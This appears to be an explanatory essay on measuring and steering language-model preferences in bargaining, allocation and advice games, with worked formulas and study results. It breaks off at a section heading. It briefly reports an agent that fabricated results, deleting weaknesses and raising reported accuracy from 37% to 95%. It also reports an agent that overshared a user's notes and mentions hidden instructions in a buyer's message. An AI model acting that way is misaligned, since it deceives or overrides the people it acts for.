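# Stability and steerability of language model preferences in negotiation, allocation and advice

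## What a model's preference is, and whose preference it should be

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of human writing to produce text in reply to text. Companies and individuals now connect these models to tools and let them act. The resulting system is called an agent, and it can post an advertisement, answer a buyer or accept an offer. Researchers studying how these systems choose use the word "preference" to mean a regular pattern in what a model picks when options trade off against each other. The term doesn't imply that the model has feelings or desires. The researchers study how to measure these patterns, whether the patterns persist when circumstances change, and how far people can shift them.

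Suppose a user tells an agent to "sell my bike for a good price". The agent has to set an asking price, decide how far and how fast to lower it, and choose between accepting a decent offer today and waiting for a better one that may come next week. It also has to decide how to treat the buyer, including whether to mention a worn latch before being asked and whether to hint at a rival bidder who doesn't exist. The instruction covers none of this, and two sellers who gave it could want different things. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an office market in which agents traded employees' real belongings, one participant wanted to come across as "nice and not a haggler", while another asked for hard bargaining and low opening bids. A broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, fetched $65 when one model sold it and $38 when a weaker model did.

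An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and its counterpart is the other side in a negotiation, whether human or AI. When the principal's instructions don't settle a trade-off, the model's choice shows its default preference. For example, an agent that meets every buyer halfway without being asked to has a default preference for splitting the difference.

### Reading preferences from choices

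Economists have long inferred what people value from what they choose, a method they call revealed preference. If a shopper takes apples when she could have afforded the pears, the economist infers that she prefers apples and expects her not to take the pears on another day when the apples are within her budget. Paul Samuelson stated that condition in 1938, and Hendrik Houthakker extended it to chains of choices in 1950. In 1967, Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases fits a concave utility function (a rule that gives each option a number, higher for better) exactly when the purchases pass a consistency test that rules out circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this history and notes a difficulty in applying the theory to machines. The classical theory assumes a single agent with an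 explicit budget, whereas tests on language models treat the prompt as a sort of budget and the generated text as the purchase. The survey therefore accepts such tests as diagnostics of a trained system, but not as proof of a stable utility function.

The method requires little of the chooser, which is much of its appeal here, since the seller who gets $38 loses money whether or not the model experiences anything. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, write that language models "don't actually want anything", but still estimate their preferences. They reason that training on human text and human feedback leaves behavioural tendencies that shape decisions, with or without experience.

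Asking a model what it would prefer is a weaker test than watching it choose, because a stated answer has no consequences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore offered 20 models pairs of tasks and made each model carry out the one it picked. In one experiment, the model could do a short or a long version of the same job. Models were more likely to pick the short version when the job was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors, and this difference was larger in more capable models. Wang and colleagues define a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, without addressing consciousness. The stakes in these experiments are low, because the only consequence of a choice is having to do the chosen task.

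### Four roles and their targets

Whether a leaning towards equal splits is good or bad depends on the model's job. Four jobs recur in research and in practice, and each has its own proper target for the model's preferences.

In laboratory studies, a model often plays a game for its own nominal payoff. The standard example is the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum with another. Cook and colleagues found that most of the models they tested gave away close to half, and their estimates imply a stronger dislike of unequal outcomes than human subjects typically show. No split is correct for a model, because it cannot spend the money. Researchers use this role to measure models' preferences, and nobody deploys a model in it.

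The bike agent is a representative, so it should follow its principal's preference within the limits of the law and honesty towards the buyer. A model that gives away half of the imaginary money in the dictator game would be giving away the seller's money if it carried that habit over to the marketplace. The participant who did not want to seem a haggler might be content with that, but the one who wanted low bids would not. An agent may also have more than one principal. Anthropic's constitution for the Claude models lists Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. A marketplace that supplies selling agents to its customers could easily earn more from quick sales than from sales where the agent holds out for a better price, and then the operator and the seller would want different agents.

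An allocator divides something among third parties, such as appointments among patients or grants among applicants. The people affected did not choose to use the model, and the principal is usually not one of them. The responsible body has to adopt a rule that it can defend to those who lose under it, and the model should follow that rule rather than its own default or the administrator's personal taste. Equal shares may be the right rule when people have equal claims but a poor one when their needs differ.

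An adviser should serve the preferences of the person it advises, including their appetite for risk, and leave the decision to them. Keeping the decision may not protect them much, however. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which passes to whoever controls information and initiative. An assistant that chooses which three of twelve offers a seller sees, and describes one of them as the safe option, has made much of the decision before she approves it. Wang and colleagues also measured, across all 20 models, a strong aversion to questions whose honest answer the asker would not welcome. They tested which questions models chose to answer, not whether the answers were softened, so the result is only a reason to check advisers for flattery.

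A model's preferences in one role do not always carry over to another. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, gave OpenAI's GPT 4 a series of gambles, sometimes telling it to act as a person of a certain age and sometimes to advise one. The model became slightly less loss averse when playing a senior citizen, meaning that it gave less extra weight to losses over equal gains, and it also became less loss averse when playing a teenager. As an adviser, it recommended less loss aversion to senior citizens than to teenagers or the middle-aged. The samples were small (ten per setting) and the model is old, but its choices as a player did not predict its advice, so testing a model as a player may not show how it will behave as an adviser. How much control the user keeps also matters. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) distinguishes advisers, coaches and delegates in multi-party bargaining, and criticises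 earlier work on autonomous negotiation for ignoring this difference in control.

### Why instructions run out

The seller could try to write better instructions. Lawyers and economists have spent decades on the same problem with human agents, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies their work to AI. A complete contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world, but people hardly ever manage to write one. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200 doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

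The gaps arise because people cannot foresee every contingency, and thinking through the ones they can foresee takes time. Some conditions are hard to describe clearly or impossible to verify afterwards. People also sometimes leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to know more later and would rather decide then. Most of these reasons apply to the bike seller. She does not imagine the buyer who offers $50 and a helmet, will not spend an evening drafting a policy for a $60 sale, and could not say exactly how pushy is too pushy.

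Between humans, culture and law supply much of what the contract omits. A friend who sells the bike for her knows without asking that he should not invent a rival bidder. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed research into AI that could fill gaps using the same norms. They were writing about systems that pursue an explicit numerical reward, but *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models and again concludes that incompleteness is unavoidable. A model trained on human writing has presumably absorbed many of these norms, but it must still choose which to apply. The norms of a street market and those of a favour between neighbours could both fit the same sale, and the seller never chose between them.

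She therefore hands over authority as well as labour. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) illustrates this with two investment portfolios. One has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the result may vary) of 10%; the other has 12% and 20%. No calculation shows which is better, because that depends on how much risk the investor will accept for the extra return. All twelve models in the study leaned towards caution, but how strongly varied between models and between developers. Two clients who give the same vague instruction can therefore end up with different portfolios because their banks bought from different AI companies. Whoever chooses the supplier probably seldom realises that they are also choosing an attitude to risk.

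Models fill some gaps in their instructions much worse than that. *Just Do It!?* (2025) documents an agent that shared a user's notes with "Full Access", the default setting, although the instruction indicated that the user knew the recipient only slightly. Another agent, told to make sure a proposal was accepted, deleted the section on weaknesses and raised the reported accuracy from 37% to 95%. Fabrication is misconduct rather than a matter of taste, and no seller should have to forbid it. But it arose in the same way as the cautious portfolio, because the model had to do something that the instruction didn't specify.

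An agent could ask the user. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* expects agents to fill in details themselves while controlling real-world side effects. The specification itself (OpenAI, 2025) recommends clarifying questions where appropriate, and warns with the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file. In practice, agents ask too rarely. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on underspecified tasks, found that unclear constraints weakened compliance, agents made few requests for clarification, and the estimated gains in compliance were limited. It advises users to state before delegation which data the agent may open, which operations it may perform and which changes need approval.

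People also vary in how well they can instruct an agent. In *Agentic Interactions*, an experiment on negotiating agents, Imas, Lee and Misra found large differences in what they call machine fluency, the ability to get an agent to pursue one's own objective. Writing may also not be the best way to convey preferences. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), about three-quarters of subjects conveyed their preferences to an AI agent at least as well through a record of their choices as through written instructions. Those who chose to delegate to the agent with written instructions expected it, on average, to do better than the agent with the choice data, but it did worse. Better instructions reduce the influence of the model's default preference, but we should not expect them to eliminate it.

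### Stability without rigidity

If a model's default preference will govern part of the outcome, it should ideally be stable. This means the model makes the same choice when only irrelevant features change, such as wording, labels or the order of the options. If an agent selling a bike takes $60 in cash over $50 and a helmet, it should do so whichever offer the buyer mentions first.

A dependable agent should still change its choice when relevant facts change. If the seller adds that she is moving abroad on Friday, the agent should settle sooner; if the frame turns out to be a collector's item, it should hold out for a higher price. An agent that split the difference with every buyer, whatever the seller needed, would be consistent but of little use to her. A fair test therefore changes some details that ought to affect the choice and some that ought not to, and penalizes an agent as strictly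 for failing to adapt as for changing its choice without good reason.

Buchanan and Foster found that their models almost always avoided portfolios that were worse in every respect, ranked the rest consistently, and responded smoothly to changes in return and risk. But moving an option to another place on the menu could change the value a model attached to it, and adding a clearly inferior third option could change how strongly it favoured one of the original two. The ranking mostly stayed the same, but these shifts become visible when two options are nearly tied, as they tend to be at the end of a negotiation.

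Steerability is how far and how predictably a deliberate intervention moves a preference towards a stated target. Here too, it matters who is steering. The agent should follow the seller's instruction to "be friendly, but nothing under $60", but not a line hidden in the buyer's message that tells it to accept $20. OpenAI names malicious instructions hidden in a website as one way an assistant comes to pursue the wrong goal. The buyer can still influence the agent properly, for example by pointing out cracked tyres, which a reasonable seller would expect the price to reflect. A workable criterion is whether the principal, on learning what moved the agent, would accept it as a reason. This is hard to apply because the seller's wishes and the buyer's pleas both reach the model as text, and a model that developers have made more responsive to instructions may become more responsive to everybody's.

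Unstable choices can cost money directly. Suppose an agent would pay $5 to swap a road bike for a mountain bike, $5 to swap that for a folding bike, and another $5 to get the road bike back. A counterpart who notices can repeatedly offer these three swaps, and each time the principal ends up with the original bike and $15 less. Economists call this a money pump. Buchanan and Foster found few such cycles in their portfolio menus, and Wang and colleagues found that cycles grow rarer as models become more capable. The influence of context that nobody introduced on purpose is probably a more pressing worry, and researchers disagree about how much of an apparent preference stays the same when that context changes.

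### The dispute over whether these are preferences at all

Some studies find structure in models' preferences. Cook and colleagues infer it from allocation games, and Buchanan and Foster infer it from portfolios. Wang and colleagues report that different models rank types of question similarly, with a median rank correlation of about 0.79 between pairs of models (1 would mean identical rankings). Mazeika and colleagues made the boldest claim in 2025. They fitted utility functions to the choices of 23 models over 500 outcomes and found that preferences grew more coherent with model scale. They also calculated the rates at which a model would exchange lives in one country for lives in another.

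Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) challenged conclusions of this sort in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They tested the cultural values of five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one part of the study, the models answered 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Khan and colleagues reversed the answer scale, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number, without changing the question. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between the human populations of the 15 countries in the data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A reader who saw only one version of the survey could therefore mistake an effect of formatting for a cultural leaning.

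Khan and colleagues added a hiring task because answers to a questionnaire may not predict behaviour. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters in contrasting tones along six cultural dimensions (individualist and collectivist, for example), then asked the models which version they favoured. They varied the rating scale, the role in the prompt (hiring manager, career coach or job applicant), whether the model compared two letters or rated each alone, and whether it had to give reasons first. Requiring reasons had an effect of 0.770 on long-term versus short-term orientation but only 0.015 on power distance, the acceptance of hierarchy. Some of these changes are less trivial than reversing a scale. For example, a model that writes out reasons does more work before it answers, and one might even want its answer to change.

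They also tried to steer each model by telling it to answer as a typical person from a given country, then measured how far its answers lay from the human ones. On average that distance was 6.14 times the distance between the human populations of different countries, and still 1.94 times after an automatic procedure optimised the prompt. Part of this gap may come from using national averages for comparison. These lie close together because averaging removes individual extremes, and a single human respondent might also land some way outside the cluster.

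In their most telling experiment, Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it would save a person from one country or a person from another, for every pair among 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model favoured some nationalities over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had reported. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it picked the middle every time. Khan and colleagues conclude that such preferences come largely from how the tester asks the question. Alternatively, the model may endorse the neutral answer when it can abstain, and the forced answers may show only how it breaks ties. Which answer matters depends on the job. An allocator can often draw lots, refer the case upwards or decline to rank people, but the bike agent has to accept or refuse the offer. In either case, a tester who reports only the forced ranking and calls it a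 deeply held value overstates the finding.

Ross and colleagues are also sceptical, but their doubts begin with competence rather than test format. When they altered the answer format, only GPT 3.5 Turbo changed its strategy significantly, and only when making offers in a bargaining game. Before interpreting a model's play, they required it to show that it understood the game. Of nine models from 2023 and early 2024, six passed for the bargaining game, three for a game about waiting for money, and two for gambles. Four preferred nothing now to a positive sum later, which shows confusion rather than impatience. A model could also behave like a human in one game and unlike any human in the next. Prompting was unreliable. When told to be more or less averse to risk or loss, GPT 4 barely changed its choices on gains and changed them in the wrong direction on losses. One worked example shifted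 its choices as intended, but two examples, a gain and a loss, gave muddled results.

The same paper also contains evidence for the opposing view. GPT 4 offered its partner 46% of the pot on average, and its offers typically varied by about two percentage points when it faced the same pot again. That is regular enough to plan around, whether or not it counts as a preference.

Cook and colleagues answer both groups of sceptics by name. They argue that newer models do show coherent concern for others' payoffs in designs that control the context and separate random noise from structure, but concede that choices in a longer job-search task were less consistent and more fragile. Khan and colleagues write that nobody should read their work as proof that such evaluations are "fundamentally invalid". The two teams disagree less about the facts than about how to describe them. When a new framing moves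 a model's choices in the same direction each time, Cook and colleagues count the movement as part of the structure, whereas Khan and colleagues treat sensitivity to how a question is asked as a reason to doubt that the model has the property.

An average alone cannot establish whether a model has a preference. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) put 960 questions about sooner and later rewards to each of 30 models, and showed that two models can both choose the long-term option 40% of the time for different reasons, one because it attends to the time horizon and the other because it favours a position on the list. Only the first can reasonably be said to have a time preference.

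*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, supports a middle position. It covers over 1.2 million choices from five models, with the same question placed inside different tasks, such as a news article or a Reddit post. Changing the task affected choices far more than rewording the question did. The models' broad rankings of outcome categories held up, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another shifted by a median factor of 2.47. Greater capability does not seem to reduce this effect. In a part of the study on attitudes to countries, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five, changed significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons between contexts, while the small Llama 3.1 8B did so in 15. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that stronger models choose more coherently, because a model can be consistent within each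 task and still weigh outcomes differently between tasks. For the bike seller, a test on bare menus may well show whether an agent prefers more money to less, but it is a poor guide to how many dollars the agent will give up to please a buyer.

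## Measuring a preference from choices

A tester who wants to know how many dollars an agent will give up to please a buyer has to turn many answers into one number. She first picks a game or menu in which two good things conflict, such as money for oneself and money for someone else. She fixes the prompt, including the form of the answer, so that only the payoffs differ between questions. She then asks each question many times in separate conversations, because a model usually samples its words from a probability distribution and may answer the same question differently. She fits a random utility model to the answers, which assumes that each option has a value plus some random noise and that the chooser takes the option with the highest total. Finally, she reports both the model's preference and the size of the noise.

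Testers sometimes neglect that last step. Suppose one agent takes $60 in cash over $50 and a helmet in 55% of conversations, and another does so in 95%. Both prefer the cash, but a seller could rely only on the second. Part of the noise comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each word. At a temperature of zero the model always picks the most probable word, so a tester who sees only the answer can't tell a narrow preference from a strong one. Buchanan and Foster set the temperature to 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

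### Splitting a pot of money

Cook and colleagues used the dictator game on ten models that anyone can download, made by Mistral, Microsoft, Google, Meta and AllenAI. In their version, Player A offers Player B a proportion p of a pot. If B accepts, A keeps the remainder; if B refuses, A keeps everything. A loses nothing if B refuses, so a purely selfish A offers nothing. The researchers varied the size of the pot, sometimes asked for a reason, and described the model's role in three ways, which gave about 120 answers per model. Some models behave very differently in different roles, so an estimate from the pooled answers averages several kinds of behaviour.

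The control was a "pie game", in which B chooses which of the two shares to take. B will presumably take the larger one, so even a selfish A should cut the pot in half. The eight models in this test mostly did so, although Mistral Small 3.1's figure was about 60% under one wording. This limits the control, because fair and selfish players give the same answer, and a model that writes "half" whenever it reads about a pot of money would also pass. The pie game is more informative about Google's Gemma 3, which offered roughly half here and nothing in the dictator game, so its answers evidently changed with the rules.

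To turn the offers into a preference, Cook and colleagues adapted a formula that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. With the pot scaled to 1, the value of an offer to Player A is

v(p) = (1 − p) − α·max(1 − 2p, 0) − β·max(2p − 1, 0)

The first term is the money A keeps. The second is a penalty for being ahead. When A keeps more than half, the gap between the two shares is 1 − 2p, and the penalty is α times that gap. The third is the corresponding penalty for being behind, with weight β. If both weights are zero, A cares only about money.

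The formula on its own would make A choose the same offer every time. Adding noise of size λ spreads her choices out, and the probability of an offer p becomes

P(p) = exp(v(p)/λ) ÷ Σ exp(v(q)/λ)

where the sum runs over every offer q on the menu, here in steps of a tenth. This way of turning values into probabilities is called softmax. When λ is tiny, A nearly always picks the best offer; when it is huge, she picks almost at random. The researchers chose the α, β and λ that make the observed answers most probable, a method known as maximum likelihood.

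Cook and colleagues report their parameters as logarithms. For Mistral v0.3, the smallest model in the study, converting them back gives α ≈ 1.81, β ≈ 1.66 and λ ≈ 0.34. Offering nothing is then worth 1 − 1.81 = −0.81, offering 40% is worth 0.6 − 1.81 × 0.2 = 0.24, and offering half is worth 0.5. The odds of choosing one offer over another are exp(d/λ), where d is the difference in value. The model should therefore choose half over 40% at about 2.2 to 1, and half over nothing at roughly 50 to 1.

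Based on the same numbers, Mistral v0.3 would choose among all eleven possible offers as follows: it would split the pot in half about 45% of the time, offer 40% of it about a fifth of the time, and offer nothing about 1% of the time. Cook and colleagues describe the noise in their estimates as "quite small". It is small enough for a clear peak at the equal split, but more than half of the predicted offers are for other amounts.

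### Do models dislike inequality more than people do?

Cook and colleagues compare the models with people using a 2022 meta-analysis by Salvatore Nunnari and Massimiliano Pozzi, from which they quote values that convert to α ≈ 0.42 and β ≈ 0.49. Excluding Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the models' α ranges from about 1.5 to 3.7. Taken at face value, these figures make the models three to nine times as averse to being ahead as people are.

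The direction of this result is reliable, but the size is not. If Player A is ahead and gives away one more cent, she loses that cent and the gap between the players shrinks by two. The gift is worth making if 2α is greater than 1, and that stays true until the shares are equal. Any α above 0.5, whether 0.6 or 6, therefore predicts an equal split. A moderate α can be distinguished from an extreme one only by how often the model misses the equal split, which also depends on the noise.

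The published equations cannot separate α and β from λ. The odds between offers depend only on (2α − 1)/λ below an equal split and only on (1 + 2β)/λ above it, so the answers determine two quantities, which are too few to recover three unknowns. For Mistral v0.3, setting α to 0.80, β to zero and λ to 0.08 gives practically the same probabilities as the published estimates, with less than half the aversion to being ahead. The narrow standard errors in the paper suggest that something outside the printed equations, perhaps the starting point of the fitting routine, selected one combination from the many that fit. If a model's offers peak at an equal split, α can't fall below 0.5 in any of these combinations, so the direction of the comparison with people doesn't change, but the estimates would not support a claim that a model is "four times as fair".

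A different experiment would fix this by varying how much B receives for each dollar A gives up, sometimes 50 cents and sometimes two dollars. The answers would then show how much money A is willing to give up for equality.

The labels are also easy to confuse. Fehr and Schmidt used α for the dislike of being behind, often called envy, and β for the dislike of being ahead, often called guilt. Cook and colleagues swap the letters and do not say which convention their human benchmark follows. If it follows the usual one, the models' α should be compared with 0.49 rather than 0.42, which changes little because the two numbers are close. The swap could matter more to someone who copied α ≈ 1.8 into software that used the usual labels, because they would build a strongly envious agent instead of a generous one.

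*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) compares a model with people more directly. The researchers took their games, payoffs and statistical model from an earlier experiment on 112 people and replaced the participants with the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model played a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first, a trust game in which one player invests and the other may keep the proceeds, and an ultimatum game in which a responder can refuse a proposed split. Each game had six sets of payoffs, and the researchers ran the full set 50 times, asking the model both what it would do and what it expected others to do. They discarded the 3.2% of answers that broke the required format.

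GPT-4o's guilt came out at 0.61, against 0.24 for the human subjects, and its envy at 0.035, against 0.16. By the reasoning above, a guilt of 0.61 is enough to make a dictator split a pot equally, while 0.24 is not. The description "more averse to inequality" fits GPT-4o's guilt but not its envy. Its choices look like those of a player who gives way when ahead and barely resists when behind. A seller who behaved this way could lose money in both situations.

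The noise estimate for GPT-4o was also lower than for people, at 1.8 against 7.2, so its choices were more regular. When moving first in prisoner's dilemmas, GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time, compared with 30% for people. Its rate hardly changed with the payoffs, while people's ranged from 18% to 43% depending on what cooperation was worth. The model also returned cooperation 98% of the time but predicted that only 67% of others would. A utility function is an odd way to summarise choices that barely depend on the payoffs, and Lu and colleagues accordingly warn that their parameters only summarise observed behaviour and do not show how the model decides.

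Some models show no such generosity. When Lu and colleagues gave the same games to o3-mini and o4-mini, two small OpenAI models trained to reason before answering, cooperation fell to nearly zero, except that both still accepted unequal offers in the ultimatum game. Gemma 3 offered nothing every time in the dictator game. Cook and colleagues could not estimate its parameters, because the noise term cannot be estimated from answers that never vary. Llama 4 Maverick had an α of about 0.17, well under the 0.5 threshold, so its best offer was also zero. Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model from the same family, was above the threshold with an α of about 2.6, but the estimate was imprecise, with a range of one standard error from roughly 1.1 to 6.2.

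### Raising the stakes

Using a single α also assumes that a chooser divides $5 and $5,000 in the same proportions. Cook and colleagues found that the size of the pot made no meaningful difference, and Lu and colleagues saw no change in GPT-4o when they raised the stated value of a point from 50 cents to $5,000. Testing this assumption was not the main aim of either study, and the results of a third study are more complicated.

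*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) repeats an experiment from Northeast India with ten language models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. In the original, Steffen Andersen and colleagues asked villagers to split real sums of 20 to 20,000 rupees in an ultimatum game. The largest sum was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. As the sum grew, proposers offered a smaller share of it. Polachek and colleagues gave the models nearly the same instructions, but added a stake of 200,000 rupees and a dictator game, in which the receiver has no say. They also told each model that it had already earned either nothing or 493 rupees. They ran each combination of game, stake and prior earnings 150 times, for a total of 3,000 queries per model.

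Only Gemini 1.5 Pro steadily lowered its share in the ultimatum game as the stakes rose. The other nine models' shares rose and fell or hardly changed. Four models were more generous than the villagers at every stake, two were less generous at every stake, and for the remaining four the comparison depended on the stake. An estimate from a $500 pot may therefore not hold for a $50,000 contract. Prior earnings made no significant difference to people's offers, but most models offered less when told they had prior earnings.

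The comparison between the two games is stronger evidence against a fixed taste for equality. An ultimatum proposer risks losing everything if the responder refuses, so she should offer at least as much as she would as a dictator. Five of the ten models instead gave more when nobody could refuse, a pattern that no single value of α produces. Polachek and colleagues interpret this as a failure to understand the strategic difference between the games. The same concern about competence led Ross and colleagues to screen models for understanding before interpreting their play. DeepSeek-R1 did not have this difficulty. It gave dictator-game receivers almost nothing, and its most common ultimatum offer was a single rupee, although it often offered more after reasoning about how little the responder would accept.

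### Choosing between portfolios

Buchanan and Foster used their portfolio menus to measure how models trade off return against risk, and they could also examine the internals of some of the models. They told each model to reply only with A or B and ended the prompt with "I choose Option". They took the model's next token, the unit of text it produces at each step, as its choice.

Before a model emits a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. With u_i for the logit of token i and τ for the temperature,

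P(i) = exp(u_i/τ) ÷ Σ exp(u_j/τ)

This has the same form as the formula for the dictator game, with the logit in place of value and temperature in place of noise. Buchanan and Foster prove that the match is exact. Suppose the model adds a separate random number, τ·ε, to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. Let each ε follow a Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of a draw below x is exp(−exp(−x)). The model then picks token i if, for every other token j, the draw ε_j is below ε_i + (u_i − u_j)/τ.

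For a given ε_i, the chance that token i beats every rival is the product of its chances of beating each one. The overall probability is the average of that product over all values of ε_i. Substituting t for exp(−ε_i) reduces the average to the integral of exp(−Kt) from zero to infinity, where K is the sum of exp((u_j − u_i)/τ) over all tokens j. The integral equals 1/K, which is the softmax formula. A language model that samples from softmax therefore has exactly the same choice probabilities as a random utility model. The economist Daniel McFadden had used random utility models for human choices since the 1970s, but he had to infer people's utilities from what they picked. A researcher with a downloadable language model can read the utilities directly.

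Softmax gives a random utility model for any set of logits, including those of an untrained model. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will value the same portfolio the same way in the next prompt, so Buchanan and Foster ran six consistency tests before estimating anything.

They then assumed that a model values a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in per cent, at

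V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here β measures dislike of risk and is unrelated to the β in the dictator game. A model with a positive β is cautious, one with a β of zero considers only the return, and one with a negative β seeks risk. A second parameter, κ, is the number of logits per unit of value. The higher κ is, the more consistently the model chooses the higher-value option, and at low κ its choices are closer to random.

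Suppose a safer portfolio has a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a riskier one has 12% and 35%. Then σ² + μ² is 100 + 36 = 136 for the safer portfolio and 1,225 + 144 = 1,369 for the riskier one. The riskier portfolio has six more points of return and 1,233 more units of risk, so a chooser is indifferent when β is 6/1,233, or about 0.0049. GPT-4o's β of about 0.007 gives the safer portfolio a value of 5.0 and the riskier one 2.4, so it leans toward the safer one. Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B has a β of 0.0033, which gives values of 5.6 and 7.5, so it leans toward the riskier one.

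How often each model would choose the option it leans towards also depends on κ. The last column below shows this frequency for this menu at a temperature of 1, based on Buchanan and Foster's estimates and ignoring any bias towards the first option.

| Model | β (dislike of risk) | κ (decisiveness) | Predicted share of safer choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.63 | 23% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 1.48 | 32% |
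| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.16 | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 0.38 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.04 | 55% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.10 | 69% |

Llama 3.1 8B has a higher β than GPT-4o but would choose the safer portfolio much less often because its κ is so low. Judged by β alone, it would seem the more cautious model, but a client who used it for this decision would get a nearly random choice between the portfolios.

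For the downloadable models, Buchanan and Foster used 680 pairs of portfolios and showed each pair twice with the positions swapped. They took half the difference between the two readings, which removes any constant bonus a model gives to the first option. They then regressed the gap between the two logits on the differences in return and in risk. The slope on return is κ, and β is minus the slope on risk divided by the slope on return. Because β is a ratio, rescaling all the logits leaves it unchanged. Unlike the dictator game, these menus vary how much return a model must give up to avoid risk, so the strength of the preference can be separated from the noise.

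OpenAI and Anthropic did not expose the logits of the closed models in the study, so Buchanan and Foster treated these models like human subjects. They did the same with Google's closed model when estimating its risk aversion. They presented 400 pairs 20 times in each order, for a total of 16,000 queries per model, and estimated β by maximum likelihood from how often the model picked each option. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate for any single pair, since a true rate of 50% could easily show up as 40% or 60%, but all the pairs together give a precise estimate of β. Pairs on which a model always gives the same answer contribute least, because they show which option the model prefers but not by how much. A tester with a limited budget should use a first round to find roughly where the model is indifferent, then choose most of the second round's pairs from that range.

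The highest of the twelve estimates of β was nearly four times the lowest. The standard errors are very small, but they measure uncertainty within one wording of the question, not variation between wordings. The model also had to answer at once, so the estimates reflect its first reaction. When Buchanan and Foster let four of the smaller models reason before answering, β fell by almost half in two of them and rose in the other two, while κ rose in all four. Reasoning made the models more decisive, but not uniformly bolder or more careful. Estimates made without reasoning therefore apply most directly to products in which the model replies without deliberating.

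### Models that know the experiment

These methods assume that a model responds to the payoffs it is given. A model trained on economics textbooks may instead recognise the experiment and repeat the published result. Cook and colleagues describe this as acting more like an economics student than a participant, and they found signs of it in the reasons that models gave. Microsoft's Phi 4, for example, justified an offer of 40% by citing game theory, "where offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". That finding comes from the ultimatum game, but in the game Phi 4 was playing, a refusal would have left it with the whole pot, so the risk of refusal was no reason to offer more.

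Gemma 3 made the same mistake but offered the minimum, explaining that the other player would accept "something rather than nothing". In this game, Gemma 3 lost nothing if the other player refused. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. Still, if two models with opposite behaviour both describe the wrong game, some of what the formula counts as a preference for equality, or as selfishness, may be remembered advice about avoiding rejection. The prompt probably encouraged the confusion by letting the second player accept or reject the offer, even though this choice could not affect the first player's interests in the usual way.

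Models may recognize the game they are playing more often as they improve. Cook and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari in which the more advanced models often identified the type of social dilemma and recalled the theoretically correct strategy. In the stakes experiment, DeepSeek-R1 also drew on material from its training when deciding what to offer.

Cook and colleagues had the same problem with a job-search task based on a 1970 model by the economist John McCall. A worker receives one wage offer a day and must either accept it for good or wait for a better one. The researchers estimated each model's patience, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the offers it accepted. In early tests, many models immediately identified the McCall problem, so the researchers retold it as the sale of a financial asset. Mistral Small 3.1 scored 0.46 higher on patience in the textbook version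 than in the disguised one, and Phi 4 scored 0.38 lower. Knowledge of the literature could explain these large differences, but so could the change of setting, and the researchers did not try to separate the two.

Portfolio menus are probably less exposed to memorized answers, because Buchanan and Foster drew the returns and risks from a grid and no textbook gives the answer for each pair. But the trade-off is standard finance, and a model may have learned that prudent investors demand extra return for extra risk. The model replies with only one letter, so there is no stated reasoning to check for this.

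Researchers disagree about the remedy. Some recommend unfamiliar games or familiar ones in disguise. George Gui and Olivier Toubia instead argue for telling the model what the experiment varies, so that it does not fill in the missing background differently in each condition. This may suit researchers who use models to simulate human subjects, but it is less useful for testing an agent before deployment, because customers will not give the agent that explanation. A recited habit still counts as a preference if it recurs in real work, but it may not recur when the agent is selling a used bike, since the advertisement need not resemble the literature on fair offers. The tester can present the same payoffs once as a textbook game and once as a bike sale, and trust the estimate for sales only if the two results agree.

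## Testing whether the preference holds when the context changes

A tester can change the whole story around a choice, for example by retelling a textbook game as a bike sale, or make a much smaller change, such as listing two offers in the opposite order. The results of reordering are easier to judge, because no seller would want the order of two offers to decide which one her agent accepts. Changes of role or setting are harder to judge, since a good agent may have reason to respond to them.

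### Order, irrelevant options and wording

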